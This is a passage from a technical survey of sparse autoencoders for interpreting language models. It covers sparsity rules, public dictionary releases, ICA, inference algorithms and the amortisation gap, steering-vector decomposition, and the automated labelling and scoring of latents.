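Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced this rule in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models. It prevents shrinkage and lets researchers set the number of active latents directly, instead of training with many values of $\lambda$ until one gives the right number. But every vector gets $k$ latents, whether its token is a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably not ideal.

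The cutoff can also make rare latents unreliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found this for GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, where they paraphrased texts on which a latent was active and checked whether it stayed active. Rare latents did so 64.5 percent of the time with $k = 32$ but only 49.7 percent with $k = 128$, even though the reconstruction improved. Dictionary width made little difference. With a larger $k$, many scores lie close to the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push a latent below it. Some of the losses may be correct, because a latent that responds to a particular word *should* switch off when the word changes. Adding a training objective that keeps active latents ranked above their nearest competitors raised the rate at which rare latents stayed active by 8.8 percentage points.

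BatchTopK deals with the fixed number of latents by applying the cutoff to a whole batch. For a batch of $B$ vectors, it keeps the $Bk$ largest scores overall:

$$z_i = h_i\,\mathbf{1}[h_i \geq H_{(Bk)}]$$

Here $H_{(Bk)}$ is the $Bk$-th largest score in the batch. The average is still $k$ latents per vector, but complicated vectors can have more and simple ones fewer. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from the data replaces the batch cutoff, so that the list for one vector doesn't depend on the other vectors in its batch.

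JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$, which it learns during training:

$$z_i = h_i\,\mathbf{1}[h_i > \theta_i]$$

The number of active latents can again vary from vector to vector, and a latent with noisy scores can have a higher threshold than others. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train these SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents (L0) rather than on their strengths. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient based on scores in a narrow band around each threshold. To reach a chosen sparsity, the loss penalises the squared difference between the actual and target number of active latents. A second penalty targets latents that activate too often, and a strong version of it eliminated all latents active on more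 than 10 percent of tokens.

No method is clearly best. McDougall and colleagues describe JumpReLU as slightly better than the alternatives at balancing sparsity against accuracy. Gao and colleagues found TopK best overall, but the threshold method in their comparison used an L1 penalty, so the two results don't conflict directly. A better balance doesn't guarantee better features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a direction for each possible vector, which would let it rebuild every vector perfectly from a single latent while revealing no structure.

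### From image patches to GPT-4

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary from photographs instead of designing one by hand. They required each patch of a photograph to be a sum of a few learned patterns. These patterns looked like short edges at different angles. Later work combined sparse coding with autoencoders.

In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and colleagues applied dictionary learning to transformers, describing a word's vector as a sum of "transformer factors". Two years later, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small open language models and found that the latents were easier to interpret than neurons or the directions produced by older methods.

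Bricken and colleagues published their study soon afterwards, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They looked most closely at a dictionary with 4,096 latents, some of which responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences or base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). Larger dictionaries kept adding rarer latents, which suggests that even this one-layer model had more features to find.

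In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest dictionary had 34 million latents, though Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million were alive. The Golden Gate Bridge direction came from this project, and its latent responded to text about the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. In GPT-2 Small, they had found latents for fairly simple patterns, such as text inside two nested pairs of quotation marks, or a token that breaks a repeated sequence. The GPT-4 latents tended to be more abstract. Some responded to the same concept in many languages, and others to technical ideas such as rings in algebra. The team warned that many latents, especially in GPT-4,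 activated on texts with no clear common theme. They also lacked the compute to train the largest SAE until its loss stopped falling.

### Dictionaries that anyone can download

Researchers who study open models can often skip the training and download a dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several large releases, all of which cover every layer of their models:

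| Release | Language models | Activations | Sparsity rule | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | TopK | SlimPajama (open) |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | JumpReLU | Google's own |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | JumpReLU | Google's own |
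| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | TopK | Qwen's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | JumpReLU | FineWeb-Edu (open) |

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to McDougall and colleagues, every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have residual-stream dictionaries of about a million. The release also includes transcoders, which model a layer's computation instead of a single vector. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), says the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Some of the dictionaries use Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of a dictionary work on its own. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*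 recommends that most people looking for features connected to a behaviour use the dictionaries of 262,000 latents with 30 to 60 latents active at a time.

Each Gemma model also has a chat version. To make its dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues started with the original model's dictionaries and continued training them on the chat model's answers to real users' prompts. This takes less compute than training from scratch and makes it easier to compare the two versions latent by latent.

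*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, provides dictionaries for seven models. Each dictionary has about 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which either 50 or 100 are active at a time. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Six of the seven are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* adds dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, because people mostly use instruction-tuned models.

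Even releases that cover every layer leave some activation vectors out of training. Some vectors, often at the first token of a text, are far larger than the rest and can dominate the reconstruction error, so *Qwen-Scope* excludes the largest ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Qwen-Scope's exact size limit isn't public, and that Llama Scope and both Gemma releases exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Users have little reason to trust these dictionaries on the excluded vectors.

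*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also measured how much variance the released dictionaries leave unexplained on ordinary text. At layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of 16,000 latents left 23 percent unexplained with about 38 latents active, and another left 19 percent unexplained with about 76 active.

### Independent component analysis

Training dictionaries on this scale takes a lot of storage and compute. Liu and Han (2026) report in *ICA Lens* that, for the first Gemma Scope, Google stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over a fifth of the compute that trained GPT-3. They propose starting with independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method that looks for directions along which the data's distribution is far from a bell curve.

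The sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve, so a direction that mixes many features should too. A direction that captures one rare feature should instead read near zero on most tokens and give a large value on a few. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis. For readings $s$ with mean $\bar{s}$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(s - \bar{s})^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(s - \bar{s})^2]\right)^2} - 3$$

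Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and about 95 for a feature that has strength 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest.

ICA first centres the activations and rescales them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. It then rotates the axes until the readings along them are as far from a bell curve as possible. A rotation can't produce more axes than there are dimensions, so ICA can't list all the features of a model in superposition. It also doesn't force most readings to be zero, so it gives a ranking of components for each vector rather than a short list.

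Cunningham and colleagues used ICA as a baseline for their SAEs. Liu and Han think comparisons like this underestimated ICA, because standard software often fails to converge on language-model activations. With a million vectors, the usual procedure converged for only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Rescaling every vector to length 1 raised this to 8 layers. Loosening the standard to accept a layer once 95 percent of its components had settled raised it to 10.

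Human annotators then examined 150 randomly chosen components from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and labeled 127 of them with high confidence. One component in GPT-2 Small scored 21.5 on a sentence of tactical advice for a video game, but only 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. The sample included only components that had converged, and 54 of them responded mainly to particular words, which makes them relatively easy to label.

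On a public benchmark, ICA was competitive with released SAEs at detecting a concept from a few components. It was better than the SAEs at disrupting one concept without affecting others when researchers changed only a small or moderate number of components. Activations along the directions that SAEs learn are also much further from a bell curve than activations along random directions, although SAE training doesn't aim for this. Liu and Han found that many ICA components resemble SAE latents, while others don't closely match any single latent. They recommend ICA for a first look at a model, to help researchers decide which layers are worth training a full dictionary on.

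## From one activation to its list of features

After training a dictionary, researchers can turn an activation vector $x$ into a list of features in two ways. They can run the autoencoder's encoder, which computes all the strengths in one pass, or they can keep only the decoder's directions and run a search for that vector. The goal of both methods is a short list of strengths $z$ for which $Dz + c$ is close to $x$, but they often give different lists.

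### A single pass through the encoder

A TopK encoder computes the scores $E(x - c) + b$, keeps the $k$ highest, and sets any negative ones among them to zero. The remaining latents form the list, and their scores are the strengths. This is very little work for a GPU, even with tens of thousands of latents.

The bottom of such a list is less reliable than the top. When Huang and colleagues paraphrased texts for GPT-2, latents that had scored just above the cutoff dropped off the list 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest above it. In a dictionary with $k = 128$, the scores on either side of the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 in 54 percent of cases.

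### Adding latents one at a time

Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published in 1993, builds the list step by step. It starts with an empty list and a residual $r = x - c$, the part of the vector still to explain. At each step it finds the direction $d_j$ with the largest dot product with $r$, adds $d_j \cdot r$ to that latent's strength, and subtracts $(d_j \cdot r)\,d_j$ from the residual.

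These strengths can go out of date, because a latent that joins the list later may overlap with earlier ones. Orthogonal matching pursuit therefore recalculates every strength after each addition:

1. Start with $r = x - c$ and an empty set $S$.
2. Compute $d_i \cdot r$ for every latent and add the latent with the largest value to $S$.
3. Find the strengths for the latents in $S$ that minimise $\|x - c - \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i\|^2$.
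4. Set $r$ to what remains, and return to step 2 unless $S$ has $k$ latents or $r$ is small enough.

The classical versions compare absolute values in step 2 and allow negative strengths. To match an SAE, one can restrict both to positive values.

Step 3 is a least-squares problem, and solving it exactly for millions of vectors is slow. Gradient pursuit instead adjusts the strengths with a gradient step, which takes less compute. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) uses it partly because it suits the chips that run neural networks.

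### An exact list that is wrong

Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, and the dictionary has exactly the right directions:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), \qquad d_3 = (0, 1)$$

Features 1 and 3 are active at strength 1, so $x = (1, 1)$, with $c$ set to zero. The dot products of $x$ with the three directions are 1, 1.4 and 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit therefore picks $d_2$, even though feature 2 is absent. At strength 1.4, $d_2$ leaves a residual of $(0.16, -0.12)$. The best match for this is $d_1$, and recalculating both strengths gives

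$$x = 0.25\,d_1 + 1.25\,d_2$$

This list rebuilds the vector exactly and is as short as the true one. But its strongest entry is a feature the vector doesn't encode, and it omits feature 3.

A less greedy algorithm wouldn't help. L1 minimisation also picks the wrong list, because the strengths in that list add up to 1.5, compared with 2 in the true list. As in the pentagon, the underlying problem is that the vector alone doesn't determine which features the model had, here because $d_2 = 0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_3$.

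With a third dimension, the choice of algorithm starts to matter. Let

$$d_1 = (1,0,0), \qquad d_2 = (\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}), \qquad d_3 = (0,1,0), \qquad x = (1,1,0)$$

Now the true list is the only exact one. Orthogonal matching pursuit still starts with $d_2$, because $d_2$ overlaps with both active features and its dot product with $x$ is 1.33. If it stops at two latents, it returns $d_2$ at 1.2 and one of the true features at 0.2. If it takes a third step, it adds the other true feature, and recalculating the strengths reduces that of $d_2$ to zero.

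An absent feature can look like the best match if its direction lies between those of several active features. A better search or a longer list fixes some of these mistakes, but others can't be fixed from the vector alone.

### Adjusting all the strengths together

FISTA, short for fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, doesn't commit to one latent at a time. It minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - c - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

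by repeatedly updating the whole list. Without the momentum that makes FISTA fast, and with only positive strengths allowed, the update is

$$z \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; z + \eta D^{T}(x - c - Dz) - \eta\lambda\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each update raises the strengths of latents that match the current residual, lowers all strengths slightly, and sets negative ones to zero.

If $z$ starts at zero, the first FISTA update has the same form as an encoder pass with $E = \eta D^{T}$ and every entry of $b$ equal to $-\eta\lambda$. Later FISTA updates correct for the overlaps between directions. An encoder makes only one pass, though learning a better $E$ during training can partly compensate.

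In the three-dimensional example with $\lambda = 0.01$, FISTA converges to strengths of 0.97 for features 1 and 3, and 0.03 for feature 2. The true features are clearly the strongest, but the list still wrongly includes feature 2.

On real activations, the methods also disagree about weak entries. Google DeepMind compared gradient pursuit with an SAE's encoder, using the same dictionary and about 40 active latents for each. For the latent the team plotted, the methods largely agreed when it was strongly active, but their strengths were barely correlated when it was weakly active. The team didn't know whether weak activations are mostly noise or the methods detect weak features differently. When they inspected a few latents by hand, neither method's activations were obviously easier to interpret.

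Gradient pursuit did give better reconstructions. With the same number of active latents, replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions usually harmed its predictions less. In a one-layer model, the best dictionary came from an SAE trained with about 99 active latents, and it stayed the best even when gradient pursuit used far fewer. The SAE settings that give the best dictionary may therefore not give the most readable lists.

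### The amortisation gap

An encoder learns one formula during training and applies it to every vector, instead of searching for the best list of features each time. Statisticians call this amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost compared with using the best list for each vector. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard SAE encoder must have this gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active at once. This is true even when the vectors contain enough information to recover the features.

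The proof uses the fact that the scores are linear until the ReLU. Ignoring constants, let $s$ be the true strengths and $F$ the matrix of true directions, so that $x = Fs$. The scores are then

$$Ex = EFs = Ws$$

where $W = EF$. When feature 1 is active alone, its own score must equal its strength, and the other scores must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes them. If feature 2 is active as well, the scores from the two features add up. Any negative effect of feature 2 on the score of feature 1, which was harmless when feature 1 was absent, now makes its reading too low. The effect must therefore be exactly zero, and the same holds for every pair of features. $W$ must then be a diagonal matrix with $n$ nonzero entries, and such a matrix has rank $n$. But $W$ can't have a rank above $d$, because every score comes from the $d$ coordinates of $x$.

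The theorem rules out an encoder that recovers *every* sparse list exactly. An encoder could still be nearly right on most of the lists that occur, and the proof doesn't apply to encoders with several layers.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated 8-dimensional data from 16 features, with three active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true strengths and those it recovered. Among encoders trained on the true strengths, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. When the methods were given the true dictionary, optimising each activation's list separately did best. When they had to learn the dictionary too, classical sparse coding scored more than 10 percent higher than the others. But optimising the lists with an SAE's learned dictionary did about as well as using its encoder.

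The last result suggests that a better search helps little if the directions are wrong. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on synthetic data with up to 10,000 features. They tested on combinations of features that they had left out of the training data. When FISTA used the true directions, a simple classifier could tell from its lists, about 97 percent of the time, whether a chosen feature was strong. Replacing the SAEs' encoder with FISTA but keeping their learned directions hardly helped, because many of those directions were far from the true ones.

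Barin-Pacela and colleagues also learned dictionaries by alternating between running FISTA and updating the directions. With up to 500 features, the method reached 92 percent accuracy on the new combinations, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe on the activations. With 5,000 features, the method also failed to learn the right directions.

Their method had a small advantage on real activations. With a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B, classifiers trained on the lists averaged 95.8 percent accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6 percent for a TopK SAE and 95.6 percent for the raw activations. These datasets don't hold out combinations of concepts, so they don't test the failure found in the synthetic data.

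A more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily produce latents that are harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries on GPT-2, had a language model describe a sample of latents from each, and tested how well the descriptions predicted when the latents would activate. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both a standard encoder and classical sparse coding. The team thinks their sparse coding was poorly tuned, and they can't yet explain why the hidden layer helped so much. Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful encoder might extract features the model doesn't use, and these scores don't rule that out.

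### Autoencoders with pursuit built in

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces MP-SAE, an autoencoder whose encoder runs matching pursuit. The encoder selects a latent, subtracts its contribution, and selects the next one based on what remains. A latent's place on the list therefore depends on the latents selected before it, whereas a standard encoder scores all latents at once.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applies the classical guarantees for matching pursuit to this design. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just selected. With enough steps, the reconstruction approaches the closest vector that any combination of the directions can produce. Users can also choose how many latents to use for each vector without retraining the dictionary.

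The guarantees don't cover whether the latents are the right ones. In the two-dimensional example, plain matching pursuit selects $d_2$ with strength 1.4 and $d_1$ with strength 0.16. If it allows negative strengths, it then adds $d_3$ with strength −0.12 and rebuilds the vector exactly, even though feature 3 was active at strength 1.

Pursuit can also replace most of the training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds a dictionary by going through a sample of activation vectors and adding each one that matching pursuit can't reconstruct well enough from those already added. This takes about 1 percent of the time needed to train an SAE, which made it practical to build dictionaries for the 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The reconstructions preserved the predictions of Pythia models (a family of small open language models) about as well as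 SAEs did, or slightly worse, but they were much worse than SAEs on Gemma 2.

### Vectors unlike the training data

An encoder is trained on ordinary activations and can fail badly on other vectors in the same space, such as steering vectors. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, made a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They ran each of 340 multiple-choice questions through Gemma 2 2B twice, once with the corrigible answer and once with the other. They then averaged the differences between the two activations and put the result through a Gemma Scope encoder.

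The encoder returned almost the same list of latents for the steering vector as for a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest latents were the same for both. The strongest, number 4888, had a strength of 95.04 on the steering vector and 89.06 on the zero vector.

The encoder's constants $b$ caused most of this. Ordinary activations contain a large component that hardly depends on the text, and the constants cancel it. For example, activations are usually strongly negative along latent 4888, so a large positive constant brings its score to around zero. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the constants. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, which makes the constants matter more. Stretching the vector to a normal length doesn't restore the missing component.

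A difference between two activations should also have negative entries, which the encoder can't output. Among the latents active on corrigible or non-corrigible answers, 51.2 percent were more active on the non-corrigible ones. One of these, latent 14004, should have had a negative strength, but the encoder set it to zero. Latent 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.82), so the encoder marked it as active, even though it rarely activated on any of the prompts. Someone reading the list would therefore try to interpret the wrong latent.

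Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations separately and then subtracting one list from the other. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and entries in the difference can be negative. Google DeepMind's team had tried something similar with GPT-2 XL, on the sentences "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The vector rebuilt from the two lists steered slightly better than the original when the team added small or large amounts of it, but clearly worse in between. In a related test, the team started with latents from the first sentence and found that including a few of the strongest latents unique to the second greatly improved the steering vector, so the negative entries seem to matter.

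Pursuit algorithms avoid the problem with the constants because they don't use the encoder. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* applies gradient pursuit to a direction that makes Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse requests. Removing a combination of two latents suppressed refusals at least as well as removing the original direction. FISTA found the same two latents, and so did taking the difference between the average lists for harmless and harmful prompts. Agreement among the three methods is better evidence than any one list, although the test of the combination used only 100 samples.

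The same approach worked less well for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. In Phi-3 Mini, the three latents it selected seemed to respond to certain answers (some of them wrong), to repeated phrases, and to text after a multiple-choice answer. Steering with their combination was less effective than steering with the original vector. In two Gemma models, no short combination of latents reproduced the effect.

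### The list for one word

The wedding experiment also shows what a list looks like for a single token. The GPT-2 XL dictionary had 131,072 latents, most of them dead, and about 60 were active on a typical token. These were the strongest on "weddings" in "I talk about weddings constantly", after allowing for what the other sentence cancelled:

| What the latent responds to | Strength |
|---|---|
| "wedding" or "weddings" | 63.1 |
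| "wedding" or "weddings" (a separate latent) | 37 |
| Plurals | 25 |
| No clear pattern | 23 |
| The piece "dings" after "Wed" | 14 |
| Words after a phrase like "talking about" | 9.5 |

The reader learns that the word is "weddings", that it is plural, and that somebody is talking about it. Three of the six latents respond to nearly the same thing, so the length of the list doesn't show how many concepts the vector contains. The table also leaves out latents that are active on most tokens, because the other sentence nearly cancels them. A list for the original vector would include them.

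The four latents that Grindrod listed for "growing" in *Moby-Dick* also varied a lot in strength. The latent for forms of "grow" reached 45 percent of its maximum, while the other three reached between 8 and 15 percent of theirs.

Some entries are more abstract. GPT-2 XL splits "Anger" into "An" and "ger", and the strongest latent on "ger", with 16 percent of the total strength on that token, responded to anger in general. Adding this latent's direction alone made the model write angry text more effectively than adding the full steering vector built from "Anger" and "Calm". However, to get the angriest text, Google DeepMind's team had to add it at about 30 times its strength on that token.

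## Naming a latent and checking its effects

An entry such as "latent 4888, strength 95" means nothing until someone finds out what latent 4888 responds to. A person can work this out by reading the texts that activate it, but a dictionary may have a million latents, so researchers usually ask a language model to write the labels. They then test each label on texts the model didn't see when writing it.

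### From activating texts to a label

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. They showed it texts on which a neuron was active and asked for a short description of the pattern. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders:

1. Run the language model and the SAE on 10 million tokens of web text, and record where each latent activates.
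2. Choose 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the latent is active.
3. Mark the active tokens, give their strengths, and ask Llama 3.1 70B what the passages have in common.
4. Test the label on other passages, some of which activate the latent and some of which don't.

The first three steps would cost about $200 for a million latents, but they miss some rare ones. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent never activated on the 10 million tokens, which the team had split into 256-token pieces. With 1,024-token pieces, only 5 percent never activated.

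The labels vary in quality. On a sentence beginning "I spoke with her", one active latent had a label about feminine pronouns and nouns for women. Another had a label about nouns for sports, social groups and objects, "often relating to concepts of identity, community, or competition", which would fit a large share of sentences.

### Scoring a label on new text

Bills and colleagues also introduced simulation scoring. A language model reads the label and predicts how active the latent will be on every token of a text. If the true strengths are $a_t$ and the predictions are $p_t$, the score is their correlation:

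$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(p_t - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}}$$

Paulo and colleagues instead treat a label as a classifier, which should separate texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether the label describes the marked tokens. A label that names the right words but not the right contexts can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. Results on either test are often reported as balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases, for which guessing gives 0.5.

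Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. With 100 passages per latent and Llama 70B as the scorer, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 latents and fuzzing about $680, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels. Fuzzing agreed best with their ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

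EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, uses a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to show how labels fail. The label "the word *stop*" is too broad. It has high recall, meaning it covers most of the texts that activate the latent, but low precision, because most texts that fit the label don't activate the latent. The label "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall.

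To put numbers on this, suppose "stop" occurs in 100 texts, in 12 of them after "don't" and in 8 after "won't". If the scorer applies each label perfectly, the results are:

| Label | Precision | Recall | Detection score, random inactive texts | Detection score, inactive texts with "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.20 | 1.00 | about 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
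| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random texts rarely contain "stop", so they almost never show that the broad label is wrong, and it scores the same as the correct one. EleutherAI acknowledges this weakness and has tried taking the inactive texts from latents with similar directions, which makes the test harder.

### How reliable the scores are

A simple rule can pass some label tests without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website with labels for many open dictionaries. The site cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the token with the strongest activation, so that token is usually in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels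 averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks on inactive texts were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer be clearly ahead. But a rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and this doesn't depend on their positions. The language models don't seem to have used the middle-token shortcut. They rarely followed it when it gave the wrong answer, although there were only 16 such cases for each model.

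The labels carry information. Chen cut texts at random points to remove the position cue and had a commercial model predict the activations of 49 latents from their labels. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting every score next to that of the best rule that ignores the label. Even beating that rule wouldn't show that the labels describe something the model learned, because dictionaries trained on models with random, untrained weights also get good label scores.

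Scores for individual latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept the latents fixed and changed the text corpus, the random choice of examples, the labelling model or the wording of the label. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the choice of examples alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 percent. With simulation or detection scoring, the ten highest-scoring latents on one random draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as expected by chance.

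Scores averaged over many latents changed less. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, including Wikipedia and code. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even when the team only reworded the labels. That result is hard to reconcile with fuzzing's good agreement with human ratings, although the two teams used different models and scored fuzzing differently. In any case, a single score is weak grounds for choosing one latent over another.

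### When matching text doesn't activate the latent

The texts that activate a latent most strongly often make it look more coherent than it is. Paulo and colleagues compared labels based only on the strongest activations with labels based on the whole range, scoring both on passages from every tenth of the range. Labels based on the strongest activations were more specific and better at rejecting inactive texts, but they missed many weak activations. Labels based on the whole range covered more of the weak activations but were sometimes too broad. Researchers who also score labels on the strongest examples, as many do, won't notice the missed activations.

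Reading activating texts also can't reveal texts that should activate the latent but don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore showed a language model 15 texts on which a latent was active and asked it to write 10 similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the latent. The prompt didn't include a label, so a bad label couldn't cause a low score. (When the team tried adding labels, the new texts activated the latents *less* often, apparently because some labels were too general.)

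One test used a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts that should have activated them, and 23 on at most a fifth. A latent meant to detect harmful requests would miss many harmful requests if it had this problem, and nobody could discover this by reading only the texts that activated it.

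To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, the team showed people 62 that had failed to activate their latents, mixed with real activating texts and unrelated ones. The raters judged 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83 percent of the real activating texts. The latents might still track something that people overlook, such as an unusual spelling. The team also excluded about four in five of the latents it sampled because they were too rare or didn't activate reliably on shortened versions of their own examples, so the 6 percent figure may not hold for the whole dictionary.

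Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, even though Paulo and colleagues found that labels score better in them. A latent in a wide dictionary may be easier to describe partly because it activates on fewer of the texts that fit its description.

### Labels based on outputs

Some latents are easier to understand from their effect on the model's output than from the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one near the end of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label got a detection score of only 0.6.

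Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, label such latents by the tokens they promote. A transformer ends by normalising the residual stream and multiplying it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Their first method, VocabProj, does the same with a latent's direction $d$:

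$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

A language model then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in $w$. Computing $w$ takes a single matrix multiplication, but the method skips the layers between the latent and the output and works worse for early layers. The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts with the latent held at a high value and records which tokens' scores change most.

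The team tested these labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five texts that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five had a higher average activation. For the output test, the model under study wrote text with the latent amplified, and again with each of two random latents amplified. A judge then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

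Labels based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 points. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best on both tests. For example, one unit was active on sentences about business competition and made words about war more likely, which together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 latents that passed both tests, the team judged the two kinds of label similar for 41 and unrelated for 13.

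Labels based on outputs can also suggest inputs that might activate latents that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 such latents in Gemma 2 2B and tried prompts built from the promoted and suppressed tokens. These prompts activated 62 percent of the residual-stream latents but only 9 percent of the MLP latents. Most of the successful prompts were a single word after the marker that starts a text, so they don't show that these latents do anything in ordinary writing.

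Paulo and colleagues score output labels by intervention. Let $g$ be text that the model writes normally, $i$ text that it writes with the latent amplified, and $z$ the label. The score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\right]$$

where $p$ comes from another language model, which estimates how likely the label is after reading the text. A very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word, which would be trivially easy to label. The team therefore compares interventions only when they change the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount.

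SAE latents scored higher on this measure than the directions of an untrained SAE, and real labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a latent with a poor input label isn't necessarily meaningless.

### What steering and ablation can show

Steering and ablation can show whether later layers respond to a latent's direction, which the texts that activate it can't, but only if the effect is larger than that of a random direction of the same length. A direction can still pass this test without being one of the model's own features.

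Suppose a model stores "cat" and "car" along perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1, and a dictionary contains only their mixture, $g = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Steering along it gives

$$x + c\,g = x + \tfrac{c}{\sqrt{2}}\,f_1 + \tfrac{c}{\sqrt{2}}\,f_2$$

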